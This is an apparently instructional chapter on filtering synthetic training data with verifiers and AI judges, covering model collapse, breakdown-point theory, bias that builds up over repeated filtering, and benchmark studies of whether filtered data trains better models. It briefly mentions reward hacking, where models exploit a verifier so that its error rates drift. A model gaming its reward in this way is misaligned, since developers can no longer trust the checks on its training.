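The formula can't correct the scores of a judge that never reports a defect. In one case in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customer transactions, the judge reported no defects and the corrected estimate was also zero, although people had confirmed 23. If a judge passes an entire synthetic dataset, the developer needs people to read a sample to estimate how many bad examples it contains.

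## How accurate a verifier has to be

A developer who has measured a verifier's error rates can easily calculate the share of bad examples that will get through. It is harder to determine how large a share a model can tolerate. The answers so far come mostly from proofs about very simple models and from small experiments. They depend on what the model is learning, how much data there is, and how often the developer repeats the cycle of generating, filtering and training.

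### Model collapse

Much of this research responds to model collapse, the decline researchers see when models train repeatedly on unfiltered generated data. Each model learns from a limited sample of the previous model's output, so it can't learn rare kinds of example that the sample happens to miss. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) uses the term whenever a model trained on generated data does worse than the model that generated it, but *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a loss of variety.

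Keeping old data makes a large difference in two earlier results that Qiao and colleagues describe, neither of which involves a filter. Both concern a toy model that estimates the mean and variance of a set of numbers, then generates new numbers from those estimates. If each round's numbers replace the previous ones, the variance eventually shrinks to zero. If the developer keeps all the numbers, including the original real data, and adds 200 per round, the expected variance in the long run is about 99% of its original value.

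### The breakdown point

Feng and colleagues worked out when a filter can prevent collapse. In their model, a generator assigns each example to one of two classes and is wrong with probability *p*. A verifier keeps a share φ of the correct examples and a share ψ of the wrong ones, so ψ is the false acceptance rate and φ is 1 minus the false rejection rate. A new classifier then trains on the examples that remain. With unlimited data, it becomes perfect if

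*p* < 1 ÷ (1 + ψ ÷ φ)

and gets every case wrong if *p* is higher. "Perfect" means that it always agrees with the best possible classifier. The value on the right is the breakdown point.

The condition follows from counting. The verifier keeps (1 − *p*) × φ of the data as correct examples and *p* × ψ as wrong ones. The correct examples outnumber the wrong ones when

(1 − *p*) × φ > *p* × ψ

and solving this for *p* gives the formula above. A majority is enough because there are only two classes. Each wrong label pushes the classifier in exactly the opposite direction from a correct one, so the larger group wins, and with unlimited data it wins everywhere.

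If a verifier accepts 90% of correct examples and 30% of wrong ones, the breakdown point is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 ÷ 0.9) = 75%. The table shows what such a verifier keeps from 10,000 examples.

| Generator's error rate | Correct examples kept | Wrong examples kept | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2,700 | 2,100 | 56% |
| 75% | 2,250 | 2,250 | 50% |
| 80% | 1,800 | 2,400 | 43% |

The breakdown point is 50% without a filter and 100% with a perfect verifier. It would be 71% for the lenient mathematics verifier that Gupta and Joshi cite, and 97% for the strict one.

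Only the ratio of the two acceptance rates matters in this formula. A verifier that keeps 9% of correct examples and 3% of wrong ones has the same 75% breakdown point as one that keeps 90% and 30%, although it keeps only a tenth as much good data. False rejections do no harm in the theory because it assumes unlimited data, but they matter a great deal to a developer with 10,000 expensive examples.

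The formula also shows how much a verifier's required accuracy depends on the generator. For a verifier that accepts 90% of correct examples, the next table gives the highest false acceptance rate at which most accepted examples are correct, and the highest at which 95% are, a target many developers would prefer.

| Generator's error rate | Limit for a correct majority | Limit for 95% correct |
|---|---|---|
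| 20% | No limit | 19% |
| 50% | 90% | 4.7% |
| 75% | 30% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.05% |

A verifier that is good enough for easy questions can therefore fail on hard ones even if its error rates stay the same. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovering knowledge with AI, describes a similar "contamination trap". As a system uses up the easy discoveries, new valid results become rarer among its candidates, so the verifier has to become more precise unless invalid candidates become rarer too.

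### Where the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes two classes, a linear classifier and unlimited data. It also assumes that the verifier judges each example independently, with the same error rates throughout. Training data for language models doesn't fully meet any of these conditions, and the assumption about the verifier is probably the most dangerous to rely on.

Correct answers have to be the majority for each kind of question, and an average over the whole dataset can hide the kinds where they aren't. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, of which 500 ask how long a library lends films. The generator gives the loan period for books in 400 of them, and a judge passes all 400. If everything else is right, only 4% of the dataset is wrong, which is far below any breakdown point. But wrong answers to the film question outnumber right ones four to one, so the model will probably learn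 the wrong period.

Feng and colleagues tested the assumption of unlimited data with simulations of the same two-class problem. A perfect verifier gave results as good as training on real data. One of the weaker verifiers gave its best results with about 10,000 selected examples and did worse with more, probably because more data removes random noise but not the verifier's systematic errors.

### Eigenvalues and news summaries

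Feng and colleagues also ran two experiments with transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots. In the first, a small transformer learned from 200,000 examples to predict a 5 × 5 matrix's eigenvalues, five numbers that a program can calculate exactly. A prediction counted as correct if its total error was within 1%.

The model often generated correct answers that it could not identify without an outside check. When it generated 50 candidates for each matrix, the best candidate was correct 60.4% of the time. The candidate it rated most probable was correct only 19.2% of the time, slightly less than the 20.2% it achieved by writing a single answer.

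The researchers then simulated verifiers that kept every correct prediction and a fixed share of the wrong ones, and trained new models on up to 10 million of the kept examples. Without verification, the new model did worse than the generator, even when trained on 50 times as much data. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. Between these extremes, performance rose with the breakdown point, and with 10 million examples the new model overtook the generator at a breakdown point of about 65%.

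Feng and colleagues describe that figure as close to the generator's error rate, as the theorem would suggest. But the generator's accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of about 80%. A breakdown point of 65% means the verifier kept about 54% of the wrong predictions. The new model beat the generator even though only about 32% of its training examples were correct. One likely reason is that eigenvalues can be wrong in many ways, so wrong answers don't all push the model in the same direction, and many of them are nearly right. Beating the generator is also easier than reaching the perfect accuracy in the theorem. The breakdown point was useful for ranking the verifiers here, but it was a poor guide to how much error the model could tolerate.

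Training on well-filtered answers can still make a strong model worse. In another test, with a looser tolerance of 2%, the researchers trained several models on a million answers from the 50-candidate search. A new model reached 84.0%, above the generator's 66%, but a model that had reached 93% fell to 87.3%.

The second experiment used news summaries. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 articles with professionally written summaries. This model then summarised all the articles. The researchers compared random choice with three other ways of choosing which summaries to keep.

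| Selection method | Result |
|---|---|
| Most words in common with the professional summary | Best at every dataset size |
| Lowest perplexity according to Llama-2 itself | Better than the generator |
| Lowest perplexity according to Llama-3 | About the same as random choice |

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, so a low value means the model might well have written it. The Llama-3 model had trained on the full dataset and wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selection didn't help.

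The paper gives two reasons. First, in the theory, φ and ψ depend on both the verifier's quality and how its errors relate to the generator's, and Llama-3's preferences matched Llama-2's text less closely. Second, Llama-2 tended to choose summaries that were easy to learn from, which helps when there are few examples. Feng and colleagues add that the summaries covered articles the generator had not trained on, so even self-selected data contained something new.

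This is weak evidence against using a stronger model as an AI judge, because the experiment filtered summaries by Llama-3's perplexity scores and didn't prompt the model to judge them. Prompting it to check each summary against the article might have produced a very different selection. The experiment does show that a model can write good text without its perplexity scores being a good filter.

The researchers calculated a breakdown point for each of the three methods, and these ranked the methods in the same order as their results after training. Summaries are never simply right or wrong, so the researchers counted each one as partly correct according to its score. Suppose four summaries score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which makes 2.0 points of "correct" and 2.0 points of "wrong" in total. Keeping the best two retains 1.4 of the correct points and 0.6 of the wrong ones, so φ is 0.7, ψ is 0.3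 and the breakdown point is 70%. Keeping the best and the worst gives 50%, the same as no filter. A developer can do this calculation before training, but needs trustworthy scores for a sample of the data.

### Less noise, more bias

Yi and colleagues, whose proof about linear regression came up at the start, studied what happens when the model is estimating a quantity and the verifier is slightly wrong about it. They split the error after one round of filtering and retraining into three parts:

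expected squared error = noise from the synthetic sample + remaining noise from the real data + (verifier's bias)²

More synthetic data shrinks the first part. Filtering shrinks the second by discarding examples that fit the generator's chance errors but not the verifier's information. The third part is the bias added when the verifier's information is itself skewed. Filtering helps when it removes more noise than it adds bias, so it helps most when the developer starts with little real data.

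Their simplest case involves a single number. Suppose library members keep books for 10 days on average, with a standard deviation of 2 days. A developer with a small sample estimates 9.2 days and generates data from that estimate. The verifier accepts any value between 8 and 14 days. This range contains the true average, but its midpoint is 11. The developer averages the accepted values to get a new estimate, then repeats the process. With unlimited synthetic data in each round, the estimates are as follows.

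| Round | Estimate (days) | Error (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 10.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10.7 | 0.7 |
| After many rounds | 11.0 | 1.0 |

The first round nearly eliminates the error. Further rounds bring the error back, because the filter removes more values on one side than on the other, which shifts the estimate until it reaches the midpoint of the range the verifier accepts. Yi and colleagues call this midpoint the verifier's "knowledge center". A stricter verifier gets the estimate there faster but doesn't change the endpoint. If the midpoint is also the true value, repeated rounds keep improving the estimate.

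A verifier with a limit on only one side is worse still. If it rejects low values but never high ones, the estimate rises without end. The proof concerns a single number, but a judge that penalizes answers for being too short and never for being too long could similarly make them longer and longer.

Two experiments with more complicated models broadly followed this pattern. In the first, an image model learned to draw handwritten digits from only 500 real images. A second model, trained to tell real digits from generated ones, acted as the verifier and kept the 10% of new images that looked most real for each digit. The researchers repeated this filtering and retraining for 40 rounds and measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated images are more like real ones. The best retrained model reached an FID of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a model trained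 on all 60,000 real images. Retraining without a filter severely degraded image quality.

The strongest verifier had trained on those 60,000 images, so the extra information came from real data through the verifier. Verifiers trained on less data produced smaller gains, and some eventually made the model worse. When the generator had also trained on all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but no longer improved the model.

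The result also depended on the measure. On a likelihood-based score, which the verifier did not favour, the model improved for roughly 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, while its images continued to look sharper. A developer who tracked only the quality the verifier rewarded would have missed the decline.

In the second experiment, a language model with 135 million parameters summarised news articles. In each round, the researchers kept the one-eighth of the summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones and retrained the model on them. Over 15 rounds, the model's score rose early and then levelled off, while without filtering it fluctuated around its starting value. This supports the prediction of early gains and a plateau, but the filter used the human summaries, and an AI judge without a reference would be less reliable.

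#### When a stricter filter makes things worse

Even a verifier that makes no mistakes can be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) extends the regression analysis to a verifier that knows the exact error of each answer and accepts those within a set tolerance. When training updates only some of the model's parameters, a common way to save compute, tightening the tolerance first reduces the final error and then increases it. The frozen parameters leave some error in the data that training can't remove, and this error averages out less well when fewer examples are accepted.

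They also found that a moderate amount of randomness in the generated answers can help. If the generator barely varies its answers, the verifier mostly accepts cases that the old model already gets right, and the new model learns little from them. With too much randomness, the added noise outweighs the benefit of more varied answers. The proof covers only linear regression, but language model developers control a similar kind of randomness with the temperature setting.

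### Sharp thresholds and gradual effects

In the first theory, a classifier switches from perfect to useless at one exact error rate, while in the second, results improve or worsen gradually as the verifier changes. The theories differ mainly in how the model handles conflicting examples.

Suppose a filter keeps 100 answers about how long the library lends films, of which 60 correctly give 7 days and 40 wrongly give 21. A classifier that picks the more common answer will always output 7, but if the share of correct answers falls to 49%, it will always output 21. A regression model that averages the answers will output 12.6 days, and each additional wrong answer will move its output a little further from the truth. A language model can behave like the classifier, giving the most likely answer every time, or more like the regression model, answering 7 in some conversations and 21 in others.

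*Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data* (El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues, 2024) extended the two-class theorem to datasets in which the number of examples is not vastly larger than the number of features. The breakdown point is the same, an error rate of 73% for a verifier that accepts 80% of correct examples and 30% of wrong ones. But accuracy declines smoothly toward chance as the error rate approaches that point, and drops suddenly only in the limiting case of unlimited data. A developer with a finite dataset should therefore expect to lose accuracy well before the breakdown point.

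They tested this on safety training for Falcon 2, an 11-billion-parameter language model. They started with 5,000 human examples and added up to 35,000 synthetic ones, each a prompt with a safer and a less safe response. To create errors, they swapped the two responses in 10% or 50% of the synthetic examples. A simulated strong verifier accepted 90% of correct examples and 20% of wrong ones, while a weak one accepted half of the correct examples and half of the wrong ones.

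Across the experiments, adding data steadily improved the model when the verifier was strong. With weak verification, performance dropped, and any benefit appeared only with very large amounts of synthetic data. The weak verifier in the Falcon test kept half the examples at random, so when 10% of the examples were wrong, 10% of those it kept were wrong too. According to the theorem, that error rate is safe given enough data, since it is far below the breakdown point of 50%. Because the researchers set the verifiers' error rates and applied them at random, the test doesn't show how well a real judge with consistent blind spots would do.

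El Firdoussi and colleagues also point out that their verifier checks only the labels, so it can't help if the generated inputs are unlike real ones. In a related test, questions and answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved training more than those from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Similarly, a judge that checks every answer about the library doesn't make the questions more like the ones members ask.

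### A lower bar for repeated training

Reinforcement learning can succeed with a much weaker verifier, at least in theory. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a common method in which a model writes several answers to the same prompt and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The outcome depends on J, the gap described earlier, which is the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts.

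If J is above zero, training eventually eliminates wrong answers, though a smaller J makes this take longer. If J is zero, accuracy doesn't improve on average, and if it is negative, wrong answers eventually replace correct ones. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6 (0.9 − 0.3), so it would work even for a generator that is wrong 80% of the time. Tests on Python programming with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and artificially corrupted rewards matched the predicted boundary at zero.

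Repeated filtering can get past the breakdown point in a similar way, if each new model reproduces the mix of answers in its training data instead of always giving the majority answer. Each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by φ ÷ ψ, which is 3 here. A generator that is right 20% of the time starts with one right answer for every four wrong ones, so the share of right answers rises to 43%, 69% and 87% over three rounds.

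Both calculations assume that the verifier's error rates stay the same while the model changes. The reward hacking experiments described earlier show that this assumption can fail badly, and Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the rates can drift. The model also has to produce a correct answer occasionally, since neither process can reinforce an answer that never appears.

Even when everything works, one type of correct solution eventually crowds out the others in this analysis. It is usually the type that was most common at the start.

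### Selection and the loss of variety

Filtering can also reduce variety in supervised training, even when the developer keeps the old data. Qiao and colleagues added a filter to the toy model that settles at 99% of its original variance when a developer keeps all earlier data. The filter keeps the numbers closest to a preferred target, as a verifier might if it had been given only a narrow set of good examples. The average then moves to the target, and the variance falls to zero as a power law in the number of rounds, quickly at first and then more slowly. They cite earlier proofs of a similar loss when people's preferences decide which outputs to keep.

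They tested selection methods on image models over ten rounds, generating four times as many images as they kept. The reference images for judging quality came from a skewed part of each dataset, much as a hospital or bank that can't share data would have only its own records. The table gives the final FID (lower is better).

| Selection method | CIFAR-10 (objects) | STL-10 (objects) | CelebA (faces) |
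|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| Closest to the average reference image | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| Closest match to the references' spread | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| Typical images from each cluster of the generated pool | 102 | 89 | 87 |
| Scores combined from ten skewed references | 71 | 65 | 69 |

On both sets of objects, the two methods that relied on a single skewed reference did worse than choosing at random. They did better than random on faces, which the researchers attribute to faces having similar structure. When the references were a fair sample of the whole dataset, selection reduced collapse. In an extreme case where the references showed only aeroplanes, the other nine types of object quickly became rarer in the training set.

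An AI judge that passes every correct answer doesn't pull the data toward one ideal in this way, but keeping only the top-scoring tenth might. Uneven rejection rates can also shift the mix of examples over repeated rounds. The German-law reviewer described earlier rejected 37% of short scenarios and 17% of questions about what a clause says. The generator had written more than one scenario for every two of those simpler questions. If each new generator reproduced the filtered mix and the rejection rates stayed the same, after five rounds there would be about one scenario for every seven simpler questions.

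## Whether higher-scoring examples train better models

An example can score highly for correctness without improving a model trained on it. To find out whether the examples a filter selects are useful, a developer has to train models on them.

### A fair test of a filter

The simplest test compares a model trained on the whole dataset with one trained only on the examples that passed the filter, but these training sets differ in size as well as quality. The filtered model may do worse because the filter kept too few examples, even if it kept good ones. If the filtered model does better, any subset of the same size might have done as well.

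A third model, trained on a random sample the same size as the filtered set, separates the effect of selecting examples by score from the effect of training on fewer examples. Comparing the filtered-set model with this one shows whether the scores pick out useful examples. Comparing the filtered-set model with the full-set model shows whether the developer should discard the rest. A filtered set can easily produce a better model than the random sample but a worse one than the full set.

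Luck also affects the comparison, because two training runs on equally good data rarely end with the same result. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an invented figure), the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 = 2.1 points, so a two-point lead is weak evidence. With five runs of each kind, the gap between the averages has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(2 ÷ 5) = 0.95 points, and the same lead is stronger evidence. Each run on randomly selected examples needs a new random selection, since a single selection may happen to be a good one.

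### Filters that helped

Iskander and colleagues compared their filtered sets with random sets and the original sets. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 ToolBench examples and a Vicuna model of the same size on 2,000 ToolAlpaca examples, choosing the examples in several ways. The pass rate is the share of test requests that the trained model handled adequately.

| Training examples | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
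|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 48% |
| Instruction meets its three requirements | 49% | 52% |
| Instruction and tool calls meet all six | 52% | 54% |
| High in-context score | 43% | 54% |
| Low in-context score | 24% | 48% |
| All six requirements and a high in-context score | 54% | 55% |
| Full set (73,000 and 4,200) | 45% | 56% |

On ToolBench, the model trained on examples selected by checking all six requirements scored 17 points higher than one trained on randomly chosen examples, and 7 points higher than one trained on the full set, which was seven times as large. On ToolAlpaca, the model trained on the full set scored slightly higher, but with only 100 test requests, each result had a margin of error of about 10 points, so these differences could all be due to chance.

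The in-context score was meant to measure an example's usefulness directly. The researchers showed the untrained model one training example, asked it to handle seven hand-written requests, and scored how closely its tool calls matched the right ones. A model trained on low-scoring examples was clearly worse than one trained on random examples. But choosing examples by high scores worked less well than choosing them by the six requirements, so on ToolBench the judge's verdicts on correctness predicted usefulness better than this direct but crude test.

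The published margins of error for the ToolBench result are about as wide as sampling 420 test requests would produce on its own, so they leave out variation between training runs. That variation is unlikely to explain a 17-point gap. The result is also less general because Iskander and colleagues had repaired or removed test requests that were unspecific, incoherent or unsolvable, the same three faults the filter looked for in training instructions. This makes the test more reliable, but it also makes the test more like the filtered data than the random data, and less like the requests of real users, which are sometimes vague.

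Pass rates rose as the researchers increased the filtered set from 1,000 examples toward 20,000, then levelled off. The judge rated only about 20,000 of ToolBench's 125,000 examples as free of faults, so a developer who wanted 50,000 such examples would have had to generate more.

*Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2025) also found a gain, for LLaVA, an older model that answers questions about images. The researchers had GPT-4o examine LLaVA's mistakes and write new questions and answers aimed at the same weaknesses. For some benchmarks, an image generator supplied the pictures. GPT-4o also rated the results from 1 to 3, and the researchers kept only those rated 3. They retrained LLaVA on its usual 625,000 examples plus about 125,000 synthetic ones and tested it on OK-VQA, a benchmark of image questions that require outside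 knowledge.

| Synthetic examples added | OK-VQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 57.0 |
| Lowest-rated only | 57.5 |
| Unfiltered | 58.8 |
| Top-rated only | 63.3 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives 61.5 instead of 63.3 for the same filtered setting, which would reduce the gain from 4.5 points to 2.7. Neither figure has error bars. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions, filtering raised the score from 72.2 to 73.0. The ratings seem to have carried some information, since the lowest-rated examples were nearly worthless. But those examples did no visible harm, and a developer with enough compute could have left them in without lowering the original score much.

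Mehri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback*, included random subsets of the same size. They generated 10,000 instructions with responses, then used feedback on a small set of good examples to improve each response. GPT-4o mini compared each response before and after revision, and the researchers kept the roughly 5,000 examples in which it preferred the revision. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on samples of these and measured how often an AI judge preferred its answers to GPT-4-Turbo's, adjusting for length.

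A model trained on a filtered set of 4,000 examples scored 42.6%, beating models trained on random subsets, while a model trained on the full 10,000 scored 44.0%. The standard error was about 1.7 points, so the filtered and full sets performed about equally well. The untrained model scored 22.9%, so training on this data at all mattered far more than filtering it. GPT-4-Turbo, which judged the benchmark, comes from the same company as the model that filtered the data. If both models give higher scores to the same style, that may explain part of the filter's advantage over random selection.

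### What happens as generators improve

In a paper on CuratorKIT, a software library for generating and filtering training data, Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the same filters to questions and answers written by three Qwen models of different sizes. The questions covered contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. One filter compared each answer with its source text, and another rated the answer's general quality. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on either the filtered or the unfiltered examples and measured how closely the wording of its answers matched reference answers (ROUGE-L, where 1 is a perfect match).

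| Generator's parameters | Unfiltered | Filtered | Relative gain | Rejected by the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.523 | 0.539 | 3.1% | 58% |
| 4 billion | 0.558 | 0.561 | 0.5% | 67% |
| 8 billion | 0.573 | 0.576 | 0.5% | 63% |

Filtering helped most with the weakest generator. Replacing that generator with the strongest one, without filtering, raised the score by 9.7%, about three times the gain from filtering. The comparison does not include randomly selected sets of the same size as the filtered ones. If the researchers trained on everything that passed, the filtered sets were less than half as large as the unfiltered ones, and the table understates the quality of the selection.

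ROUGE-L may also hide some of the benefit. It would score the library answer with 21 days and the one with 7 days nearly the same, because they share almost every word. But a separate score for faithfulness to the source rose by only 0.8% with the weakest generator and 0.2% with the strongest.

The last column of the table shows that the checks rejected about as many of the strong generator's examples as of the weak one's, although rejecting them brought much less benefit. The researchers had planted faults in 20% of the examples, so some rejections were certainly right. But the checks rejected 63%, so many of the other rejected examples were probably adequate.

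A calculation with the error rates from the first section shows why this happens. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 examples through a verifier that accepts 25% of bad examples and rejects 10% of good ones.

| Generator's error rate | Bad examples discarded | Good examples discarded | Share of discards that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,250 | 700 | 76% |
| 3% | 225 | 970 | 19% |

With the better generator, four out of five discarded examples are good. The filter still lowers the share of bad examples from 3% to 0.9%, but so few bad examples would have done little harm anyway. The good examples it discards may also be the unusual ones, which are harder to replace.

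Filtering may still be useful as generators improve, because developers tend to use a better generator for harder questions, on which its error rate may be as high as the old generator's was on easy ones. But a developer who upgrades the generator and keeps the same kind of questions should measure the filter's benefit again before paying for it.

### Filters that did no better than random choice

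*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested selection methods on two large collections, one with over a million examples from 16 sources and the other with about 440,000 real conversations in English. Several of the methods had worked well on small datasets from a single source. On the large collections, almost none of the methods tested clearly beat five random draws.

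Xia and colleagues excluded methods that rely on a stronger outside model, because rating a million examples that way cost too much. Their results therefore give little direct evidence about a good AI judge. The closest method they tested was SelectIT, in which a language model rates each example from 1 to 5 under several differently worded prompts. SelectIT marks down examples whose ratings vary between prompts.

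They did find that one simple rule, choosing longer examples, worked fairly reliably. It helped most with Llama-3-8B, a relatively weak base model. This finding also complicates other results, since many judges prefer long answers. A filter that seems to select for quality may work partly because it picks longer examples. A developer can check this by adding a baseline that selects by length alone.

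*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how selection methods perform as the pool of examples grows. Each method chose 10,000 examples, first from a pool of 200,000 and then from one of 5.8 million. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on each selection and averaged the results over seven tasks.

| How the examples were chosen | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
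|---|---|---|
| At random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| At random, equally from each source | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Most surprising to the model | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Moderately surprising to the model | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| Instruction makes the response little easier to predict | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Most similar to examples of the target task | 46.4 | 50.5 |

The random results are averages of three runs, and the others are single runs. The three methods that scored examples without regard to the task all did worse than random choice, and they did even worse with the larger pool. Selection from the larger pool is much stricter, since 10,000 examples are 5% of the small pool and 0.17% of the large one. When so small a share is selected, a flawed scoring method mostly picks examples that score highly because of the flaw. For instance, the most surprising examples in a huge pool are likely to include a lot of garbled text.

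The winning method uses a few dozen to a few hundred examples of the task the developer cares about. It runs these and the candidates through the model that will be trained, then picks the candidates whose internal representations are most similar to those of the examples. It doesn't check whether the candidates are correct. None of these methods is an AI judge, but the result shows how much selection can improve when it is based on the intended use of the data.

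A comparison with random selection should also count the compute used for scoring. Ivison and colleagues estimate that running a token through a model takes a third as much compute as training on it once. If all examples are equally long, scoring 5.8 million of them to pick 10,000 takes nearly 100 times as much compute as training on those 10,000 twice. Someone choosing at random could use that compute to train on more data. When 2.5 million examples are selected, scoring takes only about 40% as much compute as training. This fits Ivison and colleagues' finding that the similarity method beat random choice at equal compute only when it selected hundreds of thousands of examples or more. Scoring with a large judge that writes out its reasoning would take considerably more compute.

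For reasoning data, the benefit of checking answers may depend on the size of the model being trained. *OpenThoughts* (2025) compares models trained on OpenThoughts-114K, a verified dataset, with models trained on an unverified version, at sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. It concludes that verification may hurt the smaller model and help the larger one. The developers acted on a similar view when they left verification out of the later OpenThoughts3 dataset. One possible explanation for why verification might hurt the smaller model is the side effect seen in *Hint Tuning*, where a correctness filter had removed most of the long attempts at hard problems.

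### A better corpus that was no more useful

The results so far don't show whether the scores were wrong or the examples really were better but didn't train better models. Shin and Kim (2026) had evidence in *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* that their examples really were better. They studied a commercial pipeline that turns recordings of Korean medical and finance conferences into questions and answers. The pipeline has two optional stages: one corrects the transcript before a model writes the questions, and the other uses an AI judge to keep, rewrite or drop the finished pairs. They made four versions of the corpus by switching each stage on or off.

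Four AI judges and six human experts rated samples from each version without being told which version each sample came from. To test usefulness, Shin and Kim asked six small models 115 new questions, supplied the three closest question-and-answer pairs from the corpus with each one, and measured the accuracy of the models' answers.

| Version | AI judges (1–5) | Experts (1–5) | Accuracy with the corpus |
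|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 3.81 | 3.36 | 0.767 |
| Corrected transcript only | 3.90 | 3.46 | 0.706 |
| Filter only | 3.84 | 3.46 | 0.785 |
| Both stages | 3.99 | 3.58 | 0.748 |

The judges and experts rated the version with both stages highest, and all six experts preferred it to the version with neither, but its accuracy was slightly lower. Before the experiment, Shin and Kim set 0.045 as the smallest difference that would matter, and the measured difference was reliably smaller than that. Without any corpus, the models scored 0.231, so the content was useful in every version.

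The drop in accuracy came from correcting the transcript, not from the filter. Accuracy was 0.018 higher with the filter alone, a difference too small to rule out chance. The filter left about two-thirds of the pairs unchanged. Its prompt forbade adding facts, and fewer than 1% of the pairs it rewrote gained or lost a number or a technical term. It mostly made the text read better, which people noticed but which did little to help the models.

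In the main experiment, the models read the corpus while answering instead of training on it. Shin and Kim argue that a corpus that doesn't help under such favourable conditions is unlikely to help in training. That seems plausible for facts but less convincing for style or reasoning, which a model can pick up from training examples without looking anything up. As a check, they also fine-tuned two models on each version of the corpus. The version with both stages led by half a point, which was not statistically significant, and training on any version slightly lowered the models' scores.

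The result depended on the choice of test questions. A model had written many of the questions from the corrected transcripts, so some reference answers used the same wording as the corrected versions of the corpus. Shin and Kim removed questions whose wording favored one version. On the full set of 163 questions, the version with both stages would have led by 0.023 instead of trailing by 0.020. A developer who tests a filter with questions from the same pipeline could easily mistake matching wording for a gain in quality.

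### Why the results differ

The quality of the unfiltered data explains much of the difference in how well filtering works. Iskander and colleagues found faults in a much larger share of ToolBench than of ToolAlpaca, and filtering gave a large gain on ToolBench but an uncertain one on ToolAlpaca. In the speech corpus, the judges found real content rather than transcription noise in 99.6% of the pairs and rejected only about 10% as factually wrong, so a filter had little to remove. The CuratorKIT results show the same pattern within a single experiment.

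Filtering is more useful when a developer can train on only a few thousand examples. The developer has to leave out most of the dataset anyway, and choosing by score is better than choosing at random if the scores are at all informative. With millions of examples, a random sample already contains plenty of good ones, and the occasional bad one has less influence. But a developer with a very large pool is also tempted to keep only a tiny top-scoring fraction, where scoring errors do the most harm.

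Selecting examples by the same score can work better than random selection for one task and worse for another. In Ivison and colleagues' tests with the smaller pool, one method selected examples in which the instruction did little to make the response easier to predict. It scored 45.9 on AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended chat, while random selection scored 18.4. On SQuAD, which asks for short answers from a passage, the method scored 57.9 and random selection scored 83.5. The chat result would have badly misled a developer building the library model.

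Finally, some of the disagreement comes only from the choice of baseline. Mehri and colleagues' filter beat random subsets but not the full dataset, so whether the result favors filtering depends on the comparison. DS² selection beat both baselines. In the experiment with probes, random selection sometimes matched the filters at medium sizes, and selecting news summaries by Llama-3's perplexity scores worked no better than selecting them at random.

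These differences suggest that a filter is most likely to help when a developer has faulty data and can train on only part of it, and when the judge checks for faults that matter for the intended task. A filter is least likely to help when the data is already clean and the judge mainly rewards good writing. The boundary between these cases is still unclear because most of the studies used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and few repeated the filtered runs.

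### What scoring one example at a time leaves out

A judge that rates each example separately doesn't measure how varied the dataset is. Xia and colleagues concluded from their comparisons that variety matters more than quality when data comes from many sources.

Even very simple ways of making a selection more diverse can help. When Ivison and colleagues drew examples equally from each source in the smaller pool instead of purely at random, the AlpacaEval result rose from 18.4 to 33.2 without any quality score. The average over seven tasks rose by only 1.3 points, because results on some other tasks fell slightly.

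*CROWDSELECT* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared selecting training examples for variety with selecting them by several scores. The researchers started with 100,000 instructions, each with responses from 19 models and reward-model ratings of those responses. They selected 1,000 instructions, paired each with its highest-rated response, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model on the pairs. The table gives average results from three runs on MT-Bench, where an AI judge rates answers from 1 to 10. The clusters in the table are groups of similar instructions, and the researchers took equal numbers from each.

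| Selection | No clusters | 10 clusters | 30 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.36 | 6.44 | 6.72 |
| Hardest instructions | 6.65 | 6.68 | 6.74 |

Choosing hard instructions helped when the examples were not clustered. With 30 clusters, it did almost no better than random choice, so spreading the examples out gained nearly as much as scoring them. Combining three scores with clustering did better still, at 7.10. For a related base model, selecting by a direct quality score and choosing at random both gave 4.406. A match to three decimals is suspicious and may be one result that appears twice, so it is weak evidence against quality scores.

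A filter can favor variety by comparing each candidate with the examples it has already accepted. CuratorKIT has an optional check that rejects an example if its embedding is too close to that of an accepted one. The order of the examples then affects which ones are kept, so it makes sense to run the correctness check first. Otherwise the filter could accept the library answer with 21 days and then reject the correct one for being too similar.

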